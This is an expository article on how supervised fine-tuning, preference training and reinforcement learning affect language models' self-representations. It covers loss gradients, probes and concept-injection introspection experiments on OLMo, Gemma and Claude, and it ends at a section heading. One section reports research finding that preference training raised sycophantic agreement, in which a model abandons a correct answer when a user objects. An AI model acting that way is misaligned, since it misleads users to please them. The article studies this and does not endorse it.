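# How supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning shape a language model's representations of itself

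## Three training objectives and what a model can represent about itself

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of general text. The result, called a base model, continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. All later training is called post-training, and it usually combines three procedures. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and raise their probability. In contrastive preference training, they supply pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and developers raise or lower the probability of each according to a reward.

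A post-trained model will state who built it, say how sure it is of an answer, and sometimes describe its own workings. Whether these statements reflect anything inside the model, and which training procedure put it there, are open questions. One view is that preference training creates a capacity for self-monitoring by comparing one answer with another. Another is that the model already learns many characters in pretraining, and later training only adjusts them. A third is that models come to recognise themselves by acting. Here, "self-representation" means internal activity that carries information about the model's own states, outputs, errors or character and that affects what the model does. This definition is functional and implies nothing about consciousness.

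### The losses and their gradients

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An answer is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts with example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that this is simply the pretraining loss with the prompt tokens masked out, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

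The most common contrastive method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example holds a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. A frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage serves as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $s(y)$ be the log-ratio of the two models for an answer, which is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus the same quantity under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It records how much more likely the answer has become during this stage. The loss is

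$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The quantity $u$ measures how far training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one since the start, when $u$ was zero. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in the space of weights along which a quantity rises fastest. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the reference terms drop out because the reference never changes, which leaves

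$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\Big]$$

The logarithm of that ratio is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's. Each training step moves against this gradient, pushing the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, labels the weight $\sigma(-u)$ "how wrong" because it approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair backwards and falls towards 0 as the margin in favour of the chosen answer widens. With a large $\beta$, the weight falls after a smaller shift, which keeps the model near the reference.

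RL maximises the average reward $J$. The policy gradient with a baseline is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the answer and $b(x)$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. The notation $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the current model samples the answers. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates much less noisy. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a separate network to predict the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards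 (RLVR), the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one.

Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed from a comparison between examples instead of from each example alone. DPO fits that definition by construction, and SFT does not. RL is less clear-cut, but GRPO does compare answers that the model wrote itself. An answer that earns reward 1 is strongly reinforced if the other answers to the same prompt failed, and not at all if they all succeeded.

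### Three answers, worked by hand

Suppose a prompt has only three possible one-token answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model computes these from three raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is one minus that answer's probability with respect to its own logit, and the negative of the other answer's probability with respect to each other logit. For A, the gradient is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Each row below shows the push on the three logits.

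| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| DPO preferring A to B, at the reference, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| RL, expected, reward 1 for A only | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| RL, expected, reward 1 for A and for C | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.06 |

The gradient for A minus the gradient for B is (1, −1, 0), and the DPO row is this difference multiplied by $\beta$ and the starting weight of 0.5. In the RL rows, each logit moves by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. When both A and C earn reward, the average is 0.7, so B's logit moves by 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21.

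When only A is rewarded, the expected RL update has the same direction as the SFT update on A and half the size, but updates from individual samples can differ. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, sampling B changes the logits of A, B and C by (0.25, −0.35, 0.10), which suppresses B and raises C as well as A. If C is also a correct answer, even the expected updates have different directions. RL raises C, while SFT on A still lowers it because the example answer was A and the probabilities must sum to one. DPO leaves C's logit unchanged because C is not in the pair.

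That last gap between SFT and RL depends less on the loss than on the source of the answers. Text is on-policy for a model if that model generated it, and off-policy if it came from a human, another model, or a much earlier version of the same model. Suppose the developers sample from the model, keep only the correct answers, and run SFT on those. Five in seven of the remaining examples are A and two in seven are C, so the expected push is (0.21, −0.30, 0.09), which is again the direction of RL. Developers use this procedure and call it rejection sampling. Preference pairs can also be on-policy or off-policy. Lambert reports that the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, included some completions from the model being trained, whereas later recipes took both answers from other models. An experiment that compares on-policy RL with off-policy SFT therefore changes both the loss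 and the source of the answers.

In the toy case, which has three free logits, DPO raises the chosen answer's probability, but the loss doesn't require this because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a counter-example with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and a single pair preferring the first answer to the second. A policy of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, although the chosen answer has become less likely and most of the probability is on the third answer, which was not in the pair. SFT reaches zero loss only at 1, 0 and 0. Yin, Ni and colleagues also trained code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer. Under DPO all of these fell, the rejected answers' most, and the lost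 probability moved to whatever output the model had already favoured, whereas under SFT the preferred answers became more likely. DPO can therefore change behaviour a good deal without making the model more likely to give the preferred answer.

By the chain rule, the change to the weights equals the push on the logits multiplied by a matrix that describes how each logit depends on each weight. For one model and one prompt, two pushes in the same direction therefore change the weights in the same direction. This means the expected first steps of SFT on A and of RL rewarding only A would differ only in size. Any other difference inside the network has to build up later, through sampling noise, different texts, different step sizes and interactions among thousands of prompts.

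The example contains only three numbers, so it can't show what happens in the matrix itself. A push of (0.05, −0.05, 0) might strengthen a circuit that tracks the model's own confidence, or it might change how much a late layer raises the probability of certain words. The arithmetic would be the same in both cases. Claiming that one objective builds self-representation while another does not therefore requires evidence from inside trained networks.

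### Looking inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along a vector of several thousand numbers at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads it and adds its own output. A direction is a vector in the same space. Researchers often obtain one by averaging activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If $h$ is the residual stream and $v$ is a direction of unit length, $h\cdot v$ measures how strongly the direction is present.

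Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to $h$ while the model runs, and researchers observe how the output changes. A probe is a simple classifier, typically $\sigma(w\cdot h + c)$ with fitted $w$ and $c$, trained to predict a property from the activations without changing them. Both methods require the researcher to choose the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without being given one. A weighted sum of a few features reconstructs any given activation, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. A transcoder is also sparse but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. Crosscoders learn a sparse dictionary shared by two or more models.

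Probes take little compute and are widely used, but their results are easy to over-interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied prompts that pair several entities with one-word tasks, insert distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. On many trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe on the residual stream still recovered the right answer. This does not establish that the model had the answer and failed to use it, and they give a small counter-example to the stronger claim that the information was lost before the output. Suppose the correct label is 0 or 1, and the model's two logits are 0 and the label minus 2. The model always outputs 0, but the exact value of the second logit reveals the label. A probe on the hidden state would be right on every error, but so would a decoder of the logits, so the information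 was not lost.

Steering tests whether changing a model's internal representations changes its output. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with public pretraining checkpoints, Ravulapalli and Chadha took 271 wrong answers at the last checkpoint and steered towards the answer that the probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of them, while steering along a random direction of the same size corrected 21. The probe's direction can therefore affect the output, but they note that this does not show that the unmodified model uses it. The same caution applies to most steering results on self-representation.

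Comparisons between training stages can also mislead because training can move a representation without destroying it, which makes a probe fitted before the move less accurate. During RL on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half the apparent loss therefore came from using an outdated probe. However, a refitted probe can pick up a different signal that happens to predict the label.

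### Monitoring, errors and persona

The term "self-model" often covers several things that need separate tests. Self-monitoring means detecting and using information about one's own internal state. A test for it must alter or measure that state, then check whether the model's report or behaviour tracks it. In concept injection, for example, researchers add a concept's vector to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. An error representation is internal activity from which researchers can decode whether the model's own answer or reasoning step is wrong. A persona feature is a direction or learned feature that corresponds to a character or trait, such as flattery or the helpful-assistant manner. Steering along it should change the model's behaviour across many topics.

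None of these implies another. Suppose a model's activations differ between right and wrong sums. A probe will detect the errors, but the difference may reflect only that hard sums look unlike easy ones, and the rest of the network may not use it. If nothing uses it, it is an error representation but not yet a self-representation under the definition above. The binding experiments fall further short of showing a self-representation. Their probe recovers the correct answer, and the researcher compares that answer with the output and concludes that the model erred. This doesn't show whether the network makes any such comparison itself.

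Self-monitoring does not require a sense of correctness either. For example, a model could detect that someone has added a vector to its activations but have no internal signal that it got a multiplication wrong.

Persona is perhaps the easiest to mistake for the rest, because it shapes what a model says about itself. A model trained towards a modest character will probably say it made mistakes more often, including on questions it got right. Imitating training examples can also shape what a model says about itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SFT data for this open model family contains 290 prompts about the model's own identity. A model trained on them can state its name and maker correctly without needing access to its present state, much as it can state the capital of France.

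### The OLMo checkpoints as a natural experiment

Most companies release only a finished model, if they release weights at all. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions from each training stage for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 at 7 billion and Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion. Each model has a base version, followed by versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Anyone with enough hardware can run the same test on all four versions and see at which stage a property appears.

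Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and their binding task. The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials, and the models from the later stages failed on 58, 49 and 48. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. They call such comparisons observational and do not conclude that SFT caused most of the improvement, although the results suggest it. There are several reasons to agree with them.

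The training stages always come in the same order. SFT comes right after the base model, so its apparent effects include changes that any first stage of post-training would have produced, such as familiarity with the question-and-answer format. DPO always acts on a model that SFT has already changed. Even the base model has seen instruction data and reasoning traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the last phases of its training. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 complicates the sequence, because its SFT starts from the SFT checkpoint of the Think version, which is trained to reason at length before answering.

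The data change along with the objective. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the stages compare as follows.

| Stage | Amount | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 2.27 million examples | mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B (chosen), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| RL | about 105,000 prompts | the model itself |

The SFT and DPO text in this recipe is thus essentially all off-policy, and only the RL text is on-policy. If RL has a distinctive effect, the cause could be either the reward or the fact that the model wrote the text itself. The RL rewards are also not all verifiable, because another language model scores the answers for general chat.

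Ettinger and colleagues filtered out chosen answers that mention other model developers from their DPO data, but left the rejected answers unfiltered, reasoning that a bad answer can make a useful contrast. Some pairs may therefore contrast a chosen answer that mentions no other developer with a rejected answer that claims to come from another developer's model. The number of such pairs is unclear. If DPO turned out to sharpen a model's representation of who it is, the cause could be this filter rather than the loss function.

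The stages also differ in learning rate, and a stage that moves the weights further has more chance to change any given representation, whatever its objective. *WildTrace* (2026), an outside re-run of the Olmo 3 stages, used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for two passes of SFT and 10⁻⁶ for one pass of DPO, so the SFT rate was 80 times higher. For OLMo 2, Lambert gives 10⁻⁵ for SFT, and the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives 4 × 10⁻⁷ for RL at 7 billion parameters, a 25-fold difference.

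The same label can cover different algorithms. *mSFT* (2026) reports that the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 used PPO for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and GRPO for the largest. The DPO stage also differs slightly from the standard version. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a variant that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length before applying the sigmoid, with $\beta$ set to 5. For an answer of a hundred tokens, that comes to 0.05 per unit of log-probability, half the 0.1 used in the worked example.

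Some comparisons within the Olmo 3 work come closer to isolating an objective. Ettinger and colleagues took one SFT checkpoint and continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, which lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO from the same checkpoint, using chosen answers from the same source paired with a weaker model's answers, raised it to 72.9. The contrast between the answers seems to matter, since imitating the chosen ones alone lowered the score. They also ran RL directly after SFT, which took the model from 70.1 to 71.9, compared with 74.1 when DPO came in between (one evaluation run each). They also released "RL-Zero" models, trained by RL straight from the base model without SFT or DPO.

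These are benchmark scores, and an objective could raise them without changing the model's representation of itself. A proper test would train several copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same answers, vary only the loss, and then compare the models' internal representations. The open recipe makes that feasible at small scale. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran the whole post-training sequence of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from its own starting models, with DPO settings that matched the institute's logged run almost exactly. The one difference in the SFT stage was that the original run summed the loss over tokens and the re-run averaged it.

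## The view that preference training creates self-monitoring

On one view, language models acquire a limited ability to monitor their internal states from contrastive preference training, and neither pretraining nor SFT is enough to produce it. The evidence comes mostly from concept injection. In the Olmo 3.1 checkpoints, the ability first appears after DPO. In small follow-up training runs, contrastive losses produced the ability, but training the model to imitate the same answers did not.

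### How concept injection works

A concept injection trial changes a model's activations while keeping the text of the prompt fixed. If the answer depends on the change, information about the model's internal state must have reached the answer. Lindsey (2026) introduced the test with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

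1. Researchers make a vector for a concept. They ask the model to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and record the residual stream at the last token before the reply. From this they subtract the average of the same recording over many other words. The difference, $v_c$, corresponds roughly to the concept of bread.
2. They add the vector at one layer while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v_c$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey added it at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.
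3. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials. Then they ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On control trials they ask the same question and add nothing.
5. A second language model judges each reply. Lindsey's judge counted a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word.

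The rule about order exists because a steered model tends to write the injected word anyway. In one trial, the model wrote that there was no injected thought, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a detection. Such replies don't count because the model could have inferred the injection from the odd word it had just written.

The hit rate is the share of injection trials on which the model claims to detect something, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials on which it does. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always answers yes has a hit rate of 100%. In Macar and colleagues' tests, the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, claimed a detection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Google's post-trained version claimed a detection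 on 38.2% of injection trials, averaged over 500 concepts, and on no control trials. Its detection rate varied widely by concept, with 55 concepts detected at least 90% of the time and 63 never detected.

Detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. Naming is easier to explain, because adding a bread direction in a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely. To measure naming alone, Macar and colleagues begin the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, then check which concept the model names. Claiming a detection is harder to explain, because a vector for bread has no obvious link to the word "yes". Lindsey argues that something in the network must first register that its state is unusual. The main rival explanation is that injection makes "yes" more likely in general, though Lindsey found no rise in yes answers to unrelated questions.

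### Lindsey's results on Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models that Lindsey tested. With the most favourable strength, and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 both detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the production models gave a false positive in 100 control trials. (Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the gap is real.)

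The model failed on most trials. It usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones produced garbled text or a reply dominated by the concept. Sometimes the concept appeared even as the model denied noticing it. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger than the usual concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 in 100.

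The wording of the question mattered too. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. In another variant, Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention an injected concept such as bread without claiming to detect anything. The success rate stayed at 18%, which counts against the idea that models claim detections as a pretext for mentioning the concept.

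Lindsey's comparisons between models suggest that post-training affects results on this test. Base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these. Some of Anthropic's "helpful-only" variants, which share a base model with the production versions but were post-trained to minimise refusals, also gave many false positives. So the same pretrained network can produce quite different results after different post-training. But these comparisons cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training or RL, and Lindsey leaves open how much of the difference among post-trained models comes from pretraining.

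### The Olmo 3.1 checkpoints and the training runs

Macar and colleagues ran the test on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 after each training stage, using Lindsey's original 50 concepts. The base model and the SFT model both often claimed to detect something, whether or not there was anything to detect. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, and the model still had a moderate number of hits. At layer 25 and strength 4, the hit rate minus the false positive rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO.

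A negative score means that the model claimed to detect an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The judging may explain part of this. Strong injections make replies incoherent, and the judge counts an incoherent reply as a non-detection, so a model that often says yes will lose hits without losing false positives.

The official stages differ in data and learning rate as well as objective, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of DPO's loss. The training runs are much better evidence. Macar and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint and used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained on 5,000 random pairs from the Olmo preference data for one pass, in batches of eight, for a total of 625 updates. They kept the learning rate the same in every run and then varied the loss, the labels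 or the starting model.

| Model | Hits minus false positives (points) | Detected and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Margin loss with KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8 |
| DPO on the base model, no SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4 |
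| DPO, labels shuffled | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DPO, labels reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0 |
| SFT on chosen answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT on chosen answers with KL penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6 |

DPO probably doesn't produce the ability just by exposing the model to the chosen answers, because SFT on those same answers left the score about where it started. SFT on the rejected answers did no better.

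DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, which might have preserved an ability that SFT disrupts. Adding a KL penalty to SFT on the chosen answers tests this idea, because the penalty grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy. The penalty didn't help at a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the margin run. Macar and colleagues report no other value, so a stronger penalty might have a different effect. DPO without a reference model has no such restraint and still scored +12.8, so the restraint isn't necessary either.

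The ability persisted when DPO was run without a reference model, so it doesn't depend on comparing the model with an earlier copy. In the DPO gradient, the reference affects only the weight $\sigma(-u)$, so removing it changes how much each pair counts but not the direction in which the pair moves the model. With a reference, every pair starts at a weight of 0.5. Without one, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose chosen answer has a log-probability 30 units below the rejected one starts at 0.95, while a pair with the opposite gap starts at 0.05.

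The margin loss replaces DPO's formula altogether. Write $\bar\ell$ for an answer's average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (\bar\ell_c - \bar\ell_r)\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term pushes the two answers apart until the chosen one leads by 1 per token, then stops. It scores almost the same as DPO, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular shape of DPO's loss function. This loss also averages over tokens, while DPO sums over them, so the effect probably doesn't come from longer answers getting larger pushes either.

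DPO on the base model produces the ability without a separate SFT stage, although the Olmo 3 base models had already been trained on some instruction data.

A model trained on shuffled preference labels could not tell injection trials from control trials. Shuffling swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which keeps the texts and the loss but removes any consistent preference. When training starts, every pair has the same weight, so their updates cancel on average. The model's score still rose by about 12 points from the SFT checkpoint, which is odd for training with no consistent direction, but it rose only to chance, which is around zero for any model whose answers ignore the injection.

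Reversing every label produced the worst score, even though it gave the model a perfectly consistent contrast, so contrast alone is not enough. The runs support the more specific claim that the model has to learn to prefer the better of two answers.

The subject of the answers seems to matter little. Macar and colleagues sorted the pairs into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on a single domain gave between +3.8 (safety) and +14.9 (multilingual data). They conclude that no domain is necessary and that each is sufficient. The evidence that none is necessary is strong, but the evidence that each is sufficient is shaky for safety, where the error was ±2.7. Still, code pairs alone gave +8.3 and mathematics pairs alone gave +7.8, although one would expect neither to contain much about a model's inner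 states.

The last column of the table supports the view less well. After SFT on the chosen answers, the model both detected and named 4.6% of injections, more than the official DPO checkpoint did. However, this column does not subtract false positives. Given its score of −13.5, the SFT model must have claimed detections on at least 18% of control trials. A model that claims detections that often will sometimes name the right concept, because the injected vector makes the word more likely. The 28-point gap between standard DPO and SFT on the chosen answers therefore reflects both fewer false positives and better detection, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

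A second set of experiments provides some further support. Macar and colleagues trained finished models on pairs that favour affirming internal states over denying them. DPO on these pairs raised detection in most of the five models tested, while SFT on the same data often led to indiscriminate claims. The team also found a circuit in Gemma that helps produce the yes or no answer and is much weaker in the base model.

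### Whose answers the model compares

The Olmo preference data contain few or none of the model's own answers, although the phrase "self-monitoring through contrast" suggests a model that learns from its own good and bad answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the breakdown for the Instruct data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and Ettinger and colleagues describe how they built the dataset.

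| Type of pair | Number | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B |
| GPT-judged | 125,000 | one GPT-4.1 preferred, from a pool of 23 open models | the worst of the same set |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | Qwen3 32B or GPT-4o | Qwen3 0.6B or GPT-3.5 |

The developers used "delta learning", which pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer, on the theory that a model learns more from the difference between them than from either answer alone. They applied the same idea to the GPT-judged pairs. A first version used mostly capable models and didn't improve on the older OLMo 2 data, apparently because the two answers were too similar. So they made sure weak models always contributed answers, and they used the worst answer as the rejected one.

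A random sample of 5,000 pairs would contain roughly 2,400 delta-learning pairs, in which neither answer comes from Olmo. The pool for the GPT-judged pairs might include an earlier OLMo model, but training on these pairs is also almost entirely off-policy. The training teaches Olmo to favour a large, capable model's text over a small one's. Reversing the labels would train it towards the text of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

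The two answers differ in length as well as quality. Larger models write more, and before filtering, the chosen answer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues capped the difference at 100 tokens, but only for the chat and multi-turn subsets.

Blank and colleagues show that a model can learn a behavior from such pairs even when few, if any, of them demonstrate it. The behavior was sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yet only 4% of the preference data has more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, none of which shows the model giving in to a false objection.

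Their other results closely resemble those in the injection table. Delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive losses raised it at least as much. Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

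This makes the injection results more believable, since it is a separate case where contrastive training produces a behaviour that no single pair displays and that imitating the same answers produces only weakly. But it also suggests that the pattern isn't specific to self-monitoring, and that contrastive training may amplify any consistent difference between two sources. Qwen3 32B might be better than Qwen3 0.6B at telling when its activations have changed, or more likely to deny having thoughts, and Olmo might inherit either trait. Macar and colleagues drew all their pairs from one dataset, so their runs cannot rule this out. Training on pairs from teachers with known injection scores, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy, would test it directly.

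It also means that an effect of DPO seen with one recipe may not carry over to others. In Tülu 3 8B, whose developers used only GPT-judged pairs, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with delta-learning pairs, sycophancy more than doubled.

### How general the effect is

The absolute detection rates are low. With false positives near zero, the official DPO model's score of +9.8 means it missed about nine injections in ten. But low rates may understate what a model can do. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported 0.3% of them by default and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points.

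The full set of controls exists for only one model, and the result is sensitive to $\beta$. Standard DPO scored +14.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5, where the loss holds the model closest to its reference. Macar and colleagues report no similar search over settings for SFT.

Macar and colleagues also applied DPO to the Gemma 3 27B base model. The best of three settings, $\beta = 0.005$, reached +4.6, compared with −2.7 for the untrained base and +38.2 for Google's post-trained model. Their run closed less than a fifth of the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best value for Olmo, the Gemma score was −4.9. They suggest that Google's recipe includes stages or data that they could not reproduce. That is plausible, and it means the source of most of the ability in the model they studied most closely is unknown. Five thousand pairs is not much data, so a longer run might do better.

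Base models can detect tampering with their activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 32B base model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which one had been altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time in the most favourable condition, a very strong alteration at the first layer, and 37.7% of the time when the alteration was at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe could locate the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, although the model's own answers were still at chance.

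Rubin and colleagues point out that this doesn't directly test the claim about DPO, because their question presupposes a change and the model never has to determine whether one happened. But their result does limit what preference training can have created, because pretraining alone gives the network some information about changes to its activations and some ability to report it. At DPO, the model gains the narrower ability to answer yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't.

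It is also debatable whether this deserves to be called self-monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they do so by representing their own states or by reacting to an irregularity and then reporting it. Either would meet the functional definition of self-monitoring, but the second would be a much more limited ability, and nothing in the training runs favours the first.

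### What reinforcement learning adds

In the Olmo sequence, RL comes after DPO, so by then the model can already discriminate. Macar and colleagues plot the final checkpoint alongside the others but don't include it in their table of training conditions, and none of their own runs used RL. RL could in principle change the model a lot, because for the Instruct models it covers about 172,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty that would have kept the model near its DPO starting point. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, sycophantic agreement stayed about where DPO had left it, so at least one trait from the preference data can survive RL.

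RL without DPO would be the more informative case, because GRPO compares answers that the model wrote itself. RL alone should produce some discrimination if the ability depends on a consistent preference between answers, but it may not if the ability comes from the difference between strong and weak Qwen models.

The RL-Zero models are one way to test this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six of them, all with 7 billion parameters. The injection results for Olmo come from the 32-billion-parameter model, though, and a smaller model might not show the effect under any training. An RL-Zero model could also fail the test because the format is unfamiliar. Ettinger and colleagues trained these models with simple prompts because standard chat templates worked poorly on the base model. Format affected Gemma's results too. It detected fewer injections when Macar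 and colleagues removed the chat template or the speaker roles, and it made things up when they recast the conversation as a story.

Using the model that Ettinger and colleagues took straight from SFT to RL would avoid the format problem. Researchers could test it with concept injection and compare it with a model given DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. This would show whether RL on a model's own answers can produce the ability without the off-policy pairs.

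## The view that pretraining supplies the characters and later training adjusts them

Another view is that the assistant's character comes mostly from pretraining. To predict novels, interviews and forum threads, a network has to learn how people of many kinds talk and behave. On this view, the assistant is one of the characters the network learned, and post-training only selects and refines it. What the assistant says about itself would then depend mostly on the pretraining text.

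The idea goes back to the "simulators" account that the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2022. It compares a base model to a simulation engine, which can produce characters with goals and opinions without having any itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea, which they do not present as new, to current assistants and collect the evidence for it. They call the character that the model plays "the Assistant" to distinguish it from the network that generates its text.

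### Selecting a character

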